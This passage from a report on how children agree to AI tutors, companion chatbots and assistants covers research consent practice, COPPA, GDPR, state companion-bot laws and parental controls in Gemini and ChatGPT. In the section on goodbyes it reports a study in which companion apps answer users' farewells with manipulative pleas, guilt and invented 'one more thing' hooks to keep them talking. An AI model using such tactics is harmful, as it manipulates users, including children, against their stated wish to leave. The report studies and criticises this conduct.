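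Most children answered the first question with a loud yes. One child said yes but later mentioned an unfinished letter to a pen pal, went back to class to write it, and rejoined the group the following week. Others agreed to only part of an activity. They were happy for the researchers to film their play but did not want to appear on camera, so they performed it with puppets from behind a screen. With a single-signature form, they could only have accepted or refused the whole activity.

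Some children set limits without saying anything, by walking away, watching without joining in, or working only with certain researchers. Mills and colleagues think it is the researcher's job to notice this. However, their study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many children used the mat to say what they wanted and how many still kept quiet.

The research procedure closest to Maya's situation is in *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (Ocumpaugh, Paquette and colleagues, 2025), a manual for researchers who interview pupils while they use learning software. An app alerts the interviewer when a pupil has just done something interesting, and the interview often lasts less than five minutes. The interviewer first asks something like "Hey, is it cool if I talk to you now?" If the pupil says no, the interviewer confirms that saying no is always allowed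 and that the pupil can change their mind later. The interviewer may also ask, without recording, whether the pupil is all right.

A question like this takes a few seconds and works partly because a person can hear the difference between "sure" and "I guess". If Maya answered the same question on a tablet, the tablet might record both answers as yes.

Maya also needs a way to stop without announcing it to the class. Her teacher could give every child a card to turn over when they want a break, and have them all practise on the first day, before anyone is likely to need it. Repetition should help, since many of the children in the British project could not at first name the staff member responsible for their safety, but learned to after hearing the same question session after session.

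### What a child leaves behind

When a child leaves a study, someone has to decide whether to keep the information she has already given. Kim and Sohanchyk discarded the data from the two children who left after one interview and kept the data from the two who left after three. Three interviews are more useful to a researcher than one, but a six-year-old would probably not guess that the number affects whether her data is kept. It would be fairer to explain the rule at the start.

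Mills and colleagues once used deletion to make up for a refusal that an adult had overruled. In a new group at a secondary school, many pupils said they were unhappy to be there because they were missing PE or art. Their teacher told them they could not leave, and they did the activities. The team rightly excluded all the pupils' work from the research afterwards, though the pupils had still missed their lessons.

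Deletion may achieve less with an AI product. If the company behind Maya's tutor has already trained a model on her recordings, deleting them does not remove what the model learned. If the company waited until the end of the school year to train on any recordings, a child who stopped in November could still have hers deleted before they were used.

Leo might want to keep his conversations even if he leaves the app. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions and similar chatbots. A language model had classified the posts as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, so some of the writers may have been older. One user meant only to hide a conversation but later found most of the older chats missing. Another thought the company might still be keeping data even with chat history turned off.

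If Leo would lose a year of what amounts to a diary by stopping, he has a reason to stay even if he no longer likes the companion. He should be able to take a copy with him and have the company delete its copy.

### When an AI product needs a new answer

A change is material if a child who agreed to the old version might reasonably refuse the new one. Switching on memory is material, because a child may confide in a program that keeps no record and be more careful with one that does. Using a child's recordings for a new purpose, such as training, is also material, but moving a button is not.

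A new model is a harder case. Companies such as Meta can release new versions so often that children would soon stop reading if they had to answer a question about each one. But a new model can matter a lot to someone attached to the old one. One of the Reddit users described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and another compared an update to an unwanted breakup. The company's own tests could help decide which updates children should be told about. If the tests show that a new version keeps people talking longer, the company already knows that the change affects them, and it should tell Leo so before he carries on.

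The shift from homework to confiding is probably the easiest to miss because it happens without a new product release. A teenager who uses a general assistant for chemistry may start asking it whether he will be OK. The assistant could point out, once, that the company keeps personal messages the same way it keeps chemistry questions, and offer not to remember them. This would require no extra surveillance, since the assistant already has to process the messages to answer them. But if he is panicking, it should help him first and mention storage later.

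Children, like products, change over time. In the British project, the researchers still asked those aged 13 and over for written consent, so a child who turned 13 partway through could move to the written procedure. An AI product could similarly give a child a new explanation when she is old enough to understand more, instead of relying for years on what her parents accepted when she was eight.

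How often to ask is largely guesswork, because none of these studies measured how many checks a child will take seriously. The children who signed without question wanted to get on with a game, and Leo would probably tap just as quickly through any check that kept him from his companion at eleven at night. Ocumpaugh and colleagues warn researchers not to interrupt the same pupil too often. Asking once a term and after any material change seems reasonable for both Maya and Leo.

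The company could also ask Leo something he can't answer by reflex, such as which of last term's conversations he wants it to keep. If he ignores the question, the company should stop storing new conversations until he answers, because silence is not assent. It shouldn't take the companion away, or he will agree just to get it back.

### Pressure from people

Agreement is voluntary only if a child could realistically have said no. Mills and colleagues saw some children opt out of activities they had wanted to join because their friends were opting out. Teachers sometimes told pupils to change answers that seemed wrong, and the researchers occasionally caught themselves pointing out "wrong" answers too. Children who are used to being corrected may also work out which answer adults want when they ask, "Are you happy to be here?"

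Some teachers worried that pupils who had learned to opt out of the research would start opting out of ordinary lessons, so the researchers prepared quiet alternatives, such as reading. This approach would suit Maya's school, because what children do instead affects how free they are to stop. If children who stop using the tutor have to sit in the corridor, few will stop, and if they get extra playtime, the whole class will. Reading the same story with the classroom helper is neither a punishment nor a treat.

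Authority doesn't always make agreement worthless. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues report that children with cancer felt obliged to take part in research in some studies, but in others they did not necessarily feel pressured, even though people involved in their care had asked them. A child who likes and trusts her teacher may find it easier to be honest with the teacher than with a stranger.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

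Leo talks to his companion alone, so nobody in the room pressures him to stay, but the product may. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps with 200 short conversations on each, using a language model to write the user's side. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them judged whether the reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

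When users said goodbye, 59% of replies were manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Most often, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, and its results show that a companion app can work without manipulation.

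These results don't show that companies wrote such lines deliberately. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model may also learn to plead if a company trains it to keep people replying. The source makes little difference to a child, and a company can find such replies with the same kind of test.

The researchers then tested whether the replies kept people talking. They had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

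| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

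All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly one. The hint of one more thing made people curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a review of 250 conversations that people continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of them said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

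An extra minute does little harm, and many people never see these replies because they close the app without saying goodbye. In the researchers' records from three other chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, though longer conversations were more likely to include one. It is more worrying that when a user says he wants to stop, the program tries to talk him out of it. No review board would accept a researcher saying "Please don't leave, I need you" to a child who wanted to leave a study.

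The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, may not drive customers away either. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The needy reply and the one that described grabbing the user's arm put them off, but the hint put them off no more than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove the hint.

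All the participants were adults who had just met the chatbot, and guilt did not measurably affect how long they stayed. Guilt may matter more to a teenager who has talked to the same character for months. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user described a character that acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another knew the chatbot was not real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Leo could therefore correctly answer every question about what his companion is and still find it hard to leave.

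### Is Leo still agreeing?

Leo comes back every night, which might mean that he agrees each time or that he has a habit he would rather not have. His return is weak evidence either way, because people keep some habits gladly and struggle to quit others.

Some teenagers struggle to stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 318 posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. In 60 of the posts, the writers were frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. In 43, they described strong attachments to the characters, and in 15 they had quit and gone back. One user had deleted the app many times and always reinstalled it when feeling low.

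These posts show that a teenager can keep using a companion after he has stopped agreeing to it. The figures do not show how common such problems are, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess". The posts date from before November 2025, when Character.AI began to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s.

Attachment alone doesn't prove that this has happened. People are attached to their friends and still choose to see them. One of the teenagers reasonably asked whether spending a lot of time on the app was really bad if it brought joy. Leo's use is harder to call free if he has decided to stop and can't, or if he stays mainly to avoid guilt.

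A planned week off would help him find out. He might miss the companion as he would miss a friend, and that would be no cause for alarm. If he chose to go back at the end of the week, his return would be better evidence of agreement than a year of using it every evening. If he reinstalled the app on the second night, after promising himself he wouldn't, he would have learned that stopping was hard for him.

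Leo's life outside the app also offers some evidence of whether he is still choosing to use it. In 18 of the 318 posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. If Leo happily skips the companion when his cousin stays for the weekend, he is probably still choosing it on other nights. If he leaves his cousin downstairs to go and talk to it, someone should ask him about it. Lost sleep and neglected schoolwork are worth noticing, but they can't settle the question, since teenagers also freely choose to stay up late and avoid homework.

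The company has better evidence than his parents do, and using it wouldn't require sharing his conversations with them. It could count how often he says good night and is still typing half an hour later, and show the number only to him. It could also test whether the chatbot's pleading brings teenagers back by removing it for half of them, but that would be another experiment on children, and removing it for everyone would be simpler.

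### What a continuing yes requires

A child's yes should cover only the product explained to her, and it should last only until that product changes in a way that matters to her, a scheduled check is due, or she says stop. She should be able to stop in one step, without punishment, messages pleading with her to stay, or losing her work or conversations.

Maya's teacher would therefore go through a few pictures with her each term, and again if the company started doing something new with her voice. Between those checks, the teacher would watch for signs that Maya had changed her mind. Maya could read with the helper for a week and then return to the tutor, because a child who thinks stopping is final may not dare to stop.

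Leo should be able to pause his companion for as long as he likes and find his conversations as he left them, unless he has asked the company to delete them. When he types "good night", the companion should reply "good night" and send nothing more until he opens the app again. Some laws now require companion apps to remind minors to take breaks, but a reminder will not help him much if the companion then begs him to stay.

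## What laws on children and AI ask for

The laws that require break reminders are about a year old. The main US law on children online is much older. It covers children's data and requires the parents' agreement but not the child's.

### COPPA and the parent's yes

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, covers services directed to children under 13 and any other service that actually knows a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule. According to the FTC's *COPPA* policy statement, covered services must tell parents how they handle children's information and get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose it.

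A company has to make a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is the child's parent. The rule lists several ways to do this. A parent can return a signed form, pay with a card, speak to trained staff by phone or video, answer questions that a twelve-year-old in the household couldn't, or send a photo of an identity document along with one of their own face. If the company doesn't disclose the child's information to anyone else, an email or text message with a follow-up step is enough. None of these methods tests whether the parent understood what they agreed to, so a father can pass any of them without knowing that a toy keeps recordings.

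The child's answer has no legal effect. If a father buys his daughter a talking rabbit and agrees to let its maker collect her voice, she can't stop it by objecting. He also holds the rights to see the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. One provision protects her from pressure by barring a company from making her reveal more than it reasonably needs to let her take part in an activity.

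The FTC revised the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's information to other companies, unless the service can't work without it. The FTC explained that disclosure to train AI doesn't qualify for this exception. The rabbit's owner could therefore agree to the toy but refuse to let its maker pass recordings to an AI developer. This is better than a single consent to everything, but it doesn't cover what the maker itself does with the recordings. The revised rule also counts voiceprints as personal information and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

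Maya's mother signed a technology form, but COPPA may not have required her consent. Under FTC guidance, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the children's information only for the school's educational purposes. The FTC proposed in 2024 to write this into the COPPA rule, with conditions, but left it out of the final version because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own student privacy rules. The district can therefore consent in place of Maya's mother, who would otherwise have consented on Maya's behalf. It is less clear whether improving the tutor counts as an educational purpose, and Maya's own refusal should matter most for that use.

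Under COPPA, a child's own agreement doesn't count until the child turns 13. The law then stops applying and leaves only Leo's tap, even though children are unlikely to mature that much in a day.

### Finding out who is a child

COPPA applies to a general-audience service only if the company running it knows that a child is using it. Many services ask only for a date of birth, and a child can enter a false one. The FTC wants companies to use better methods, such as estimating a user's age from her face or checking an identity document. But these methods usually collect personal information, which would require a parent's consent if the user is a child, and the company doesn't yet know whether she is.

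The FTC's policy statement deals with this problem. The commissioners approved it by 2 votes to 0 on 25 February 2026, according to *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology*, a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman. The FTC will not act against a general or mixed-audience service that collects information without parental consent to determine age, provided the service uses the information for nothing else, deletes it promptly, keeps it secure and chooses a reasonably accurate method. If the check shows that a user is eleven, the service knows it has a child user and must follow COPPA in full.

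This is sensible, since nobody can ask a child the right questions without knowing roughly how old she is, but it lets a company scan her face before she or her parents have agreed to anything. The statement requires clear notice to parents and children, which the company can put in its privacy policy. A child needs to be told about the scan in a sentence or two when she is in front of the camera, and to have another way of showing her age if she doesn't want her face scanned.

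### Europe lets some teenagers agree

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives more weight to a teenager's own consent. Under Article 8, when an online service relies on consent to process personal data, a child aged 16 or over can give it. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Each country can lower the age to as low as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and Sweden 13, as did the UK while it was still a member.

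Leo is fourteen, so his own consent would be enough in Sweden or Italy but not in Germany. France has an unusual rule that requires a child under 15 and a parent to consent jointly. This is very close to assent plus parental permission in research, and it shows that a law can require a company to ask both the child and the parent.

Teenagers can also withdraw their consent, and the GDPR requires companies to make this as easy as giving it. The right to have data erased is especially strong for data that a person handed over as a child. According to a recital, an explanatory note in the regulation, preventive or counselling services offered directly to children should not need a parent's consent. This would let a child get help with something he can't tell his parents. Leo might say his companion gives him that kind of help, but it is an entertainment app rather than a counselling service.

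Article 8 applies only when consent is the legal ground for processing data, and consent is one of six such grounds. A company can often argue that it needs the data to fulfil a contract or has a legitimate interest in it, and a state school will usually say that it is carrying out a public task. If Maya went to school in Europe, her school might not need consent from her or her mother. Their refusal would still have some legal force, because if they objected, the school would have to stop processing her data unless it could show compelling reasons to continue.

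The UK data protection regulator's children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, goes beyond consent. It sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. It asks companies to put the child's best interests first, set privacy to high by default, explain briefly how they use data at the moment they use it, and avoid nudging children into weakening their protections. A service that lets parents monitor a child should also show the child an obvious sign when they are doing so. Under this standard, Leo should be able to tell when his parents are monitoring him, though the code does not let him refuse.

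Italy is one of the few countries whose law treats using AI separately from handing over data. Its 2025 law on artificial intelligence requires a parent's consent both for a child under 14 to use AI and for the related data processing. From 14, teenagers can consent to the data processing themselves, provided that the information about it is easy to find and understand. The law requires agreement to the use itself only from parents of children under 14, not from children.

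### What the state chatbot laws require

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to direct users to help if they mention suicide or self-harm.

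Ten of the laws then in place had extra rules for minors. They generally required reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer, along with tools for parents to manage privacy and screen time. Most applied only if the company knew, or had reason to know, that a user was a minor. Colorado and Georgia required companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia did so only where this was proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Connecticut barred companies from offering minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

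California and New York already had laws on AI companions and have since passed stricter ones. California's first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed its successor, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains what California is replacing, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reprints the new statute. New York's older law has required crisis protocols and regular notices since November 2025, as described in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's new law on 28 October.

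| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Age checks** | None, and the rules for minors apply only if the company knows a user's age | The company finds out each user's age or treats everyone as a child | The company must check age before offering the banned features, and a user's word that he is an adult is not enough |
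| **Disclosure** | Minors must hear that they are talking to AI | Repeated notices, in language that suits a child | The chatbot may not suggest that it is human |
| **Reminders** | A suggestion to take a break every three hours | Usage reminders, with default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | Regular notices during long use, under the 2025 law |
| **Parental tools** | None | Parents can change the time limits, memory and notifications, and can block a child under 16 | Parents cannot unlock the banned features |
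| **Banned features** | Sexually explicit content | Fourteen behaviours, including simulated romance, claims to have feelings and discouraging breaks | Twelve features, including simulated companionship, flattery and emotional appeals |

The three-hour reminder was unlikely to reach many children. If Leo talks to his companion for ninety minutes every evening, he will never see one. SB 1119 sets a default daily limit that is shorter than the old three-hour interval. SB 1119 also bans chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often, which should cover many of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. But companies only have to take reasonable measures, so an occasional plea to stay would not necessarily break the law.

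SB 1119 repeals the old rules for minors from 1 January 2027, but most of its own rules don't start until 1 July. As the statute is written, California law on AI companions will apparently not require break reminders for minors during those six months.

SB 1119 comes closer than SB 243 to requiring companies to find out whether children understand. Disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By 2028, and every two years after, companies must test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests could reveal confusing menus. But a child can find the right setting without knowing what it does to her data, and companies don't have to check what an individual child has understood before she starts using the AI.

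The law's rules on telling children about alerts are also fairly good. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the company must warn the child that the parent may get alerts about signs of risk. If the company concludes that the child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert the linked parent or help the child reach a crisis line. When it alerts a parent, it must tell the child. It should not send the alert if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. Leo could therefore know the rule before he confided in his companion.

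He would have much less say over the settings. Under SB 1119, the companion's memory of earlier conversations is off by default, and only a parent who links an account can switch it on. Leo's companion couldn't draw on what he had said on earlier nights about quarrels with his brother unless he told his parents about the app and persuaded them to change the setting. From 16, a user can choose to return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. This is one of the few provisions in these laws that let a minor's own choice change what a chatbot may do.

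Most of these laws do little for Maya. California defines a companion partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, which a reading tutor probably lacks, and most other states' laws exempt chatbots with narrow functions. These limits may be reasonable for rules about romance and flattery, but they leave a child whom adults have told to use an AI with no right under these laws to be asked whether she minds.

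### Should parents decide?

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (CHATBOT Act, 2026), would give parents much more control. It would require a family account run by a parent before a child under 13 could use a chatbot. For users aged 13 to 17, it would require the verifiable parental consent that COPPA requires for younger children. A parent could withdraw that consent at any time, and the company would then have to disable the account. The bill excludes products limited to education, so Maya's tutor would probably fall outside it too.

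The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent an amended version of the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate on 5 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The announcement argues that the bill would put parents, "not Big Tech, in charge". This argument has considerable merit, because a company that profits from long conversations is a poor judge of how long a fourteen-year-old should talk, and his parents at least know him. Leo's parents have never asked which app he uses, and a consent request would make them ask.

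But the bill as introduced in April gave parents much more than the power to consent or refuse. A family account would let them read a full record of their child's conversations, analyse it with tools, and get an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. The bill did not require the company to tell the teenager about any of this. A researcher who told parents they could read an adolescent's interviews, but didn't tell the adolescent, would have trouble with a review board.

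The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the CHATBOT Act. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would be applying a law written for children of 12 and under to students about to finish high school. He points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's verified permission to borrow a library book or look something up on Wikipedia. Stored conversations could also be exposed through hacking or a family dispute. Companies that fear liability may start checking everyone's age, even though the bill says they don't have to.

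The comparison with a library is persuasive for a general assistant that answers a question about volcanoes. It is weaker for Leo's companion because, unlike a library book, the companion stores what he said about his brother, and its maker earns more when he uses it until midnight. The EFF's worry about surveillance seems stronger, since Leo refused to let his parents read a full record.

The bill contains a compromise that EFF acknowledges but gives little weight. Parents could consent to a teenager's account without creating a family account. They would then not get the record of his conversations, and the company would fix the main settings at their most protective level. Leo and his parents could agree on this if they discussed it, but the bill doesn't require them to discuss it.

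In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, supports parental controls but opposes age checks for all users, legal time limits and bans. She would have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and the device would then send that information to apps and websites. This would avoid scanning everybody's face, but it would depend on parents marking the device, and a fourteen-year-old whose parents never asked about his apps might well have an unmarked phone.

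These three positions differ on how much parents should control and who should build the controls, but all of them leave families to decide whether to listen to the child. The August committee meeting is a small example. The committee also advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit the use of minors' data to train AI (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose longer memory for a child's chatbot because it could help with tasks such as learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky. Both had a point, but in Liu's account neither suggested that teenagers might have a view on what the chatbot remembers about them.

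### Should anyone be able to say yes?

New York's law forbids companion features for everyone under 18, even if their parents would allow them. Fox Rothschild, a law firm that summarised the bill before Hochul signed it, lists the main ones. A chatbot may not simulate companionship with a minor, imply that it has a relationship with them, flatter them, present its output as its own opinion, or use personal matters they mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue and that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

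If Leo lived in New York, his AI companion could not lawfully continue in that role. It could not bring up last night's quarrel, and neither Leo nor his parents could agree to an exception. Some members of Congress want a similar rule nationwide. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026).

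The main argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on what a child understands. Under the New York State Senate text, an output is deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", the children for whom consent forms work worst. Fox Rothschild also notes that the law voids any contract term that waives a company's liability or shifts it to someone else. A company therefore could not use a box that a child had ticked as a defense, which removes one of the dangers of an assent screen.

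The ban also has drawbacks for children. AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, expects the law to restrict tutoring and homework help. That may be exaggerated, but the law's wording is broad. The banned features include content that goes beyond a direct response to a prompt, and good tutors often ask unprompted questions. Courts or regulators will have to decide what this provision covers.

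Age checks matter much more under a ban, because a mistake can shut someone out. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies there must offer users several ways to prove their age, including one that doesn't need government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. The EFF objects that the GUARD Act gives no appeal to users whom the software wrongly judges to be under 18, and no role to parents.

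Leo would object for a simpler reason. He likes his companion, and nobody asked him. The ban could still be right, since review boards also turn down studies that teenagers would gladly join. But the boards judge each study individually, whereas New York's law covers a well-run companion such as Flourish along with the ones that plead with users to stay. A legislature that removes something many teenagers value should at least hear from some of them first. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child would expect this even if it agreed with the ban.

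### Agreeing to data and agreeing to talk

COPPA and Article 8 regulate whether a company may process a child's information. Suppose the maker of the toy rabbit deleted each recording as soon as the toy answered, and collected nothing else. COPPA has an exception for this, so the maker would not need a parent's consent. The child's privacy would be much better protected, but she could still be frightened of the rabbit, grow attached to it or believe something false that it told her, and no data law would require anyone to ask whether she wanted it in her room.

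Conversely, Leo might be happy to talk to his companion every night but hate the idea of staff reading the conversations. A request for consent to data processing is the right way to ask him about that. In the United States, though, a single tap usually covers both the conversation and everything the company does with it.

The newer chatbot laws regulate the conversation itself through bans, default settings and notices. A child can see a notice that she is talking to AI and carry on without being asked anything, so the notice can't record her assent, and a child who would rather stop has to work that out for herself. This matters most for Maya, because the laws that let her school agree to the data processing have no provision for when she says she doesn't want to read to the tutor.

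A legislature could give children more say without abandoning parental control. Under California's SB 1119, only a parent can change a companion's memory setting. If Leo's parents link their account and switch memory on to make the companion more useful, and Leo later decides he wants it to forget, he has to ask them to switch it off. The law could instead keep memory off unless a parent and the teenager had both agreed to it, as French law does for data, and let either of them switch it off.

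## How consent works in AI assistants, companions, tutors and toys

The law mostly lets companies decide what, if anything, to ask a child. A good sign-up process would include separate questions about whether she wants to use the AI and whether she agrees to have a parent supervise her. Leo, who wanted his AI companion but refused to let his parents monitor it, would answer yes to the first and no to the second. OpenAI now lets a fourteen-year-old use ChatGPT and decline parental supervision. Google doesn't seem to ask a nine-year-old either question.

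### Gemini for a nine-year-old

Suppose Maya's mother gives her a tablet and sets up a Google account for her. Maya is under 13, so her mother manages the account through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children.

Maya's mother first gets a long notice. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* warns that the account gives access to many services, including some that Google has not designed for children. Generative AI comes at the end of the first item on a list, after Google Assistant, the Chrome browser and web search. Google may collect Maya's searches, her questions to Gemini, her voice and her location, and use them to improve its services and develop new ones. A mother who agrees to all this to give her daughter an email address has technically been told about AI, but she may not remember it.

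According to Google's current help page, a parent must separately turn on Gemini in Family Link before a child under 13 can use it. The parent gets an email when the child first activates it, and can turn it off at any time. Google doesn't offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

In 2025 the default was reversed. Li's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* reported that Google had emailed parents to say that their children would soon have access to Gemini, that parents could disable it, and that Google would notify them when a child first used it. A parent who missed the email would have heard about Gemini only after their child had started using it. In *Potential COPPA Violations in Google’s Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked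 the FTC to investigate. They argued that an opt-out is not enough because COPPA requires a parent's consent in advance, and again before a material change.

Google has since switched to requiring the parent to act first. It may have done so within months, because Common Sense Media's September 2025 review, *Gemini Under 13*, already describes access as something parents can turn on. The complaint had asked for this change but didn't necessarily cause it.

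Maya's part is to open the app. Google's instructions to parents don't include asking her whether she wants it. If she doesn't, she can leave it unopened and lose nothing, so Gemini at home is easier for her to refuse than the reading tutor at school.

Google gives most of the explanation to Maya's mother and asks her to tell Maya that Gemini is not a person and can't think or feel, that she shouldn't treat it as a friend or tell it secrets, and that she should double-check what it says. This approach has some merit, since a mother knows which words her daughter will understand. But EPIC and Fairplay object that young children can't be expected to check an AI's answers, and that Google is handing its own responsibility to parents. If a mother never opens the help page, her child gets only the explanation that Gemini gives.

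Common Sense Media's testers found that Gemini clearly told children it was a computer and not a friend, but that its answers were, on average, written for pupils of about sixteen. Only a quarter of the answers were below an eighth-grade reading level. If Maya asked Gemini what happens to her questions, she might not be able to read the reply. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated the under-13 version high risk, though Google may have improved it in the fifteen months since.

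Her mother's choices are crude too. *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the control as all or nothing, although Google appears to be working on daily time limits. As of early November, Gemini filtered its replies to children but could not notify parents of what a child had said. Google also appears to be building alerts for parents whose children talk about self-harm, according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026).

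The Family Link disclosure says Maya can choose to manage her own account when she turns 13, but that seems to be out of date. Creative Collaboration's *Google changes key parental control setting in wake of high-profile criticism* (2026) reports that Google began requiring a parent's approval in January. Kate Charlet, who leads Google's work on privacy and safety, said that protections would stay until "both the parent and teen feel ready". This means a teenager who feels ready still has to wait until the parent agrees.

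### ChatGPT for a fourteen-year-old

Suppose Leo also uses ChatGPT for his chemistry homework. In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter content rules. Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026) that the company tries to enrol all young users automatically. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over harm to young people, some of whom had died.

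Leo therefore gets the teenage version whether he wants it or not, and OpenAI can put him in it without involving his parents. Their supervision is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how it works:

1. Leo or one of his parents sends the other an invitation by email or text message.
2. The other person accepts it, which links the two accounts.
3. The parent gets a list of about a dozen settings, such as memory, voice and "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable. Leo can see the settings but can't change them.
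4. Either of them can end the link at any time. If Leo ends it, OpenAI tells his parent.

If Leo ignores the invitation, he can still use ChatGPT, and his parents get no controls or alerts. He can therefore agree to use the AI without agreeing to supervision, and he can change his mind about supervision later. His parents have much less power, since they can schedule quiet hours only while he accepts the link. If they don't want him to use ChatGPT at all, they will have to talk to him or take away his phone.

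Linking accounts doesn't let Leo's parents read his conversations. They may get an alert if OpenAI's reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of an eating disorder, or if OpenAI closes his account over violence. The alert briefly describes the concern and leaves out what Leo wrote. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that employees review everything the system flags before the company notifies a parent, and it aims to do so within an hour.

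This is close to the arrangement Leo might have accepted with his aunt, with alerts in an emergency and privacy otherwise. Someone should still tell him that his conversations are private from his parents but not necessarily from OpenAI's staff. He might reasonably prefer that strangers read them rather than his mother, or the reverse, but he can't make that choice if he thinks nobody is reading them.

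The alerts may not always arrive. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. But OpenAI also warns that the alerts may miss some concerns, and parents who assume that no alert means no problem could be badly mistaken.

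### What is on by default

OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default and lets the company use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. The name describes the benefit but omits the use of conversations. A fourteen-year-old could easily leave the setting on out of politeness. A name like "Use my chats to train AI" would at least make the request clear.

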